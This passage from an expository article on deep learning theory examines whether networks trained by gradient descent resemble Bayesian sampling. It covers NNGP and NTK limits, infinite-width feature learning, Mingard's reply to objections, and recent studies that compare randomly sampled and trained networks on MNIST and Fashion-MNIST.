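The same co-author concedes that the match holds only for some distributions of starting weights. If every run starts with all weights at zero, for instance, SGD does not behave like Bayesian sampling with that starting distribution as the prior. Suppose the one-weight model $f(x,w)=wx$ is trained on the observation $y=1$ at $x=1$. Gradient descent from $w=0$ ends at $w=1$, but a prior that puts all its probability on $w=0$ gives $w=1$ probability zero, however much data arrive. Random starts avoid the problem only if they are spread widely enough to cover the solutions.

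He also notes that the finding does not imply that exact Bayesian inference would predict better than SGD. SGD could follow the prior closely and still add a small inductive bias that improves its predictions.

The comparison is also too coarse to show that trained networks meet the strict definition of a Bayesian rule. In the ReLU example, the trained ensemble fails the label-averaging test because its variance is 0.949 instead of 1, a discrepancy too small to see on a plot where agreement means being within a factor of ten. Mingard and colleagues suggest that their result further justifies using deep ensembles to measure uncertainty. All their test images came from the same source as the training images, so they may be right for inputs like the training data, but error bars matter most for inputs from other sources.

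### Hidden layers that adapt to the labels

Another objection is that the results hold on these tasks but may not extend to harder ones. It is based on feature learning, in which hidden units come to respond to things that are useful for the task. For example, a network that learns to recognise cars may develop units that respond to wheels. This cannot happen in the NNGP or NTK limit, because the hidden units' responses do not adapt to the labels.

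Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, showed that this results from the network's scaling, not from infinite width itself. They considered every way of multiplying each layer's weights, their initial variance and the learning rate by powers of the width. For a single hidden layer, one such choice is the mean-field scaling, which in the ReLU example replaces the factor $\sqrt{2/m}$ in front of the sum with $\sqrt2/m$ and multiplies the learning rate by $m$.

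Suppose the only training example has target 1 at $x_1$, the network's output there starts at 0, and one hidden unit has $u_j\cdot x_1=1$ and $v_j=1$. Under the NTK scaling with 10,000 units, training raises this unit's response at $x_1$ from 1 to 1.007, and the change is smaller in a wider network. Under the mean-field scaling, the response rises to about 1.83 at any large width, because the output weights start with so little influence that the hidden units have to change substantially before the network can fit the target.

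Yang and Hu proved that every scaling in their family for which training is stable and changes the function falls into exactly one of two groups. In the first, training changes the last hidden layer's responses by an amount that does not vanish as width grows. In the second, training follows a fixed kernel. The proof covers tanh and a smooth approximation to ReLU. The standard parameterisation belongs to the second group, but a real network that uses it can still learn features because its width is finite.

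The difference matters most when a network trains on one task and its hidden layers are then reused for another, often by fitting a new last layer to the hidden responses. In a fixed-kernel limit, the inner products between these responses stay the same as at the random start, so training on the first task has no effect on the second. Yang and Hu tested two tasks that depend on learned features: completing word analogies with vectors learned from text, and classifying images from a handful of examples. On both, infinite-width networks with feature learning did better than the fixed-kernel limits and better than finite networks, which improved towards the feature-learning limit as they grew wider. To make the calculations feasible, Yang and Hu used a simplified formula for linear networks with one hidden layer.

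Yang and Hu conclude that these feature-learning limits are "incompatible with any Bayesian perspective". With the mean-field scaling, the starting output of a network of width $m$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 at width 10,000 and zero in the limit. Infinitely wide networks therefore all start from the same function and, given the same training data in the same order, end at the same function, so an ensemble of them would have no spread.

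This applies to their limits but not to feature learning in general, because a Bayesian network's kernel also adapts to the targets when the dataset grows with the width. Helias and colleagues regard feature learning as central to why real networks outperform the NNGP and need fewer examples to reach a given accuracy.

The objection to Mingard and colleagues is that an NNGP can match trained networks on images of digits and clothing because these tasks hardly require learned features. On a task that does require learned features, gradient descent could find functions to which the NNGP assigns almost no probability.

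### Mingard's reply

Mingard has replied that the NNGP is only a tool for estimating how much of the weight space near the starting point each function occupies, so it doesn't matter whether the NNGP itself learns features. He thinks feature learning matters because it lets a narrow network represent the function, not because it steers training towards better functions. In his view, a wide enough network already contains useful features at random, so it does not need to learn any.

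He supports this with a thought experiment in which one draws the earlier layers at random, freezes them, and then draws the last layer at random until the network fits the data, discarding any frozen layers that make a fit impossible. He argues that, at any width, this gives the same distribution over functions as drawing all the layers together, and that adapting the earlier layers therefore gives random sampling no advantage.

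That is true at infinite width, but in a finite network the exact posterior gives more weight to earlier layers that explain the data well, which is a form of feature learning. Suppose that one setting of these layers lets one in a hundred draws of the last layer fit the data, and another lets one in a million fit. Sampling whole networks at random and keeping only those that fit would keep the first setting 10,000 times as often as the second, whereas the thought experiment gives them equal weight.

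The experiments therefore measure only the combined effect of two gaps, one between the NNGP and random sampling of a finite network, and one between random sampling and gradient descent. The first gap may not be negligible, because the NNGP limit assumes a dataset that is small compared with the width, and the main experiment used 10,000 training images and layers of 1,024 units. Mingard has said he would fully accept his conclusion about features only after a rigorous comparison between randomly sampled finite networks and the same networks trained by SGD.

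### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

*Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) gives some support to Mingard's view that learning features is not what makes networks generalise. It reports that current theories of feature learning capture how strongly a network's hidden representations change during training, but mostly fail to predict how well the network generalises. This does not establish his view, because the quality of the features may matter even if the amount of change does not.

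Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, with some regions of weight space harder to reach than others. They find that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a tempered version of the weight posterior (one with the likelihood raised to some power), corrected for how accessible each region is. Their experiments support this correspondence. The tempering and the correction make this distribution different from the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

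*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the claim that training draws networks from the Bayesian posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Langevin training would sample from the posterior in principle, but only after unrealistically long runs. SGD has the further problem that its distribution over weights is not Bayesian on small scales. The paper defends a weaker claim, that the architecture's bias toward simple functions takes effect as long as the optimiser samples low-loss weight settings reasonably fairly.

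The most direct evidence comes from *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026), which measured random sampling in finite networks without using an NNGP. It describes two earlier studies that disagreed. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than those trained with SGD. A 2026 study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics on much larger datasets. In many of its models, typical weight settings with low training loss generalised at least as well as those found by highly tuned SGD.

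Pakman and colleagues studied datasets of intermediate size using convolutional networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each restricted to $-1$ or $1$. This restriction makes the number of weight settings finite, and they aimed to count how many of the settings that fit the training data reach each level of test accuracy. They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to return to accuracies it has already visited often. The penalty needed to make it visit all accuracies equally often measures how common each one is. The table compares the most common accuracy with the accuracy gradient descent reaches, for the smallest of their three networks.

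| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Gradient descent did better in every case, but its lead fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points on MNIST and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. The lead generally shrank for the other networks too, with a few exceptions between 300 and 600 images. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile the two earlier studies and fit the closer agreement that Mingard and colleagues found with more training images.

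Measured by the ratio of errors, the trained network's lead grew on MNIST. The randomly sampled network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The lead in accuracy therefore shrank partly because both methods were approaching 100%. On Fashion-MNIST, the error ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is unclear whether the two methods would agree at 10,000 images, the size of Mingard's training sets. Networks with two-valued weights may also behave differently from ordinary ones, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge. Extending the measurement would be hard, since their longest run, with 600 images, took 645 hours on a workstation with several graphics processors.
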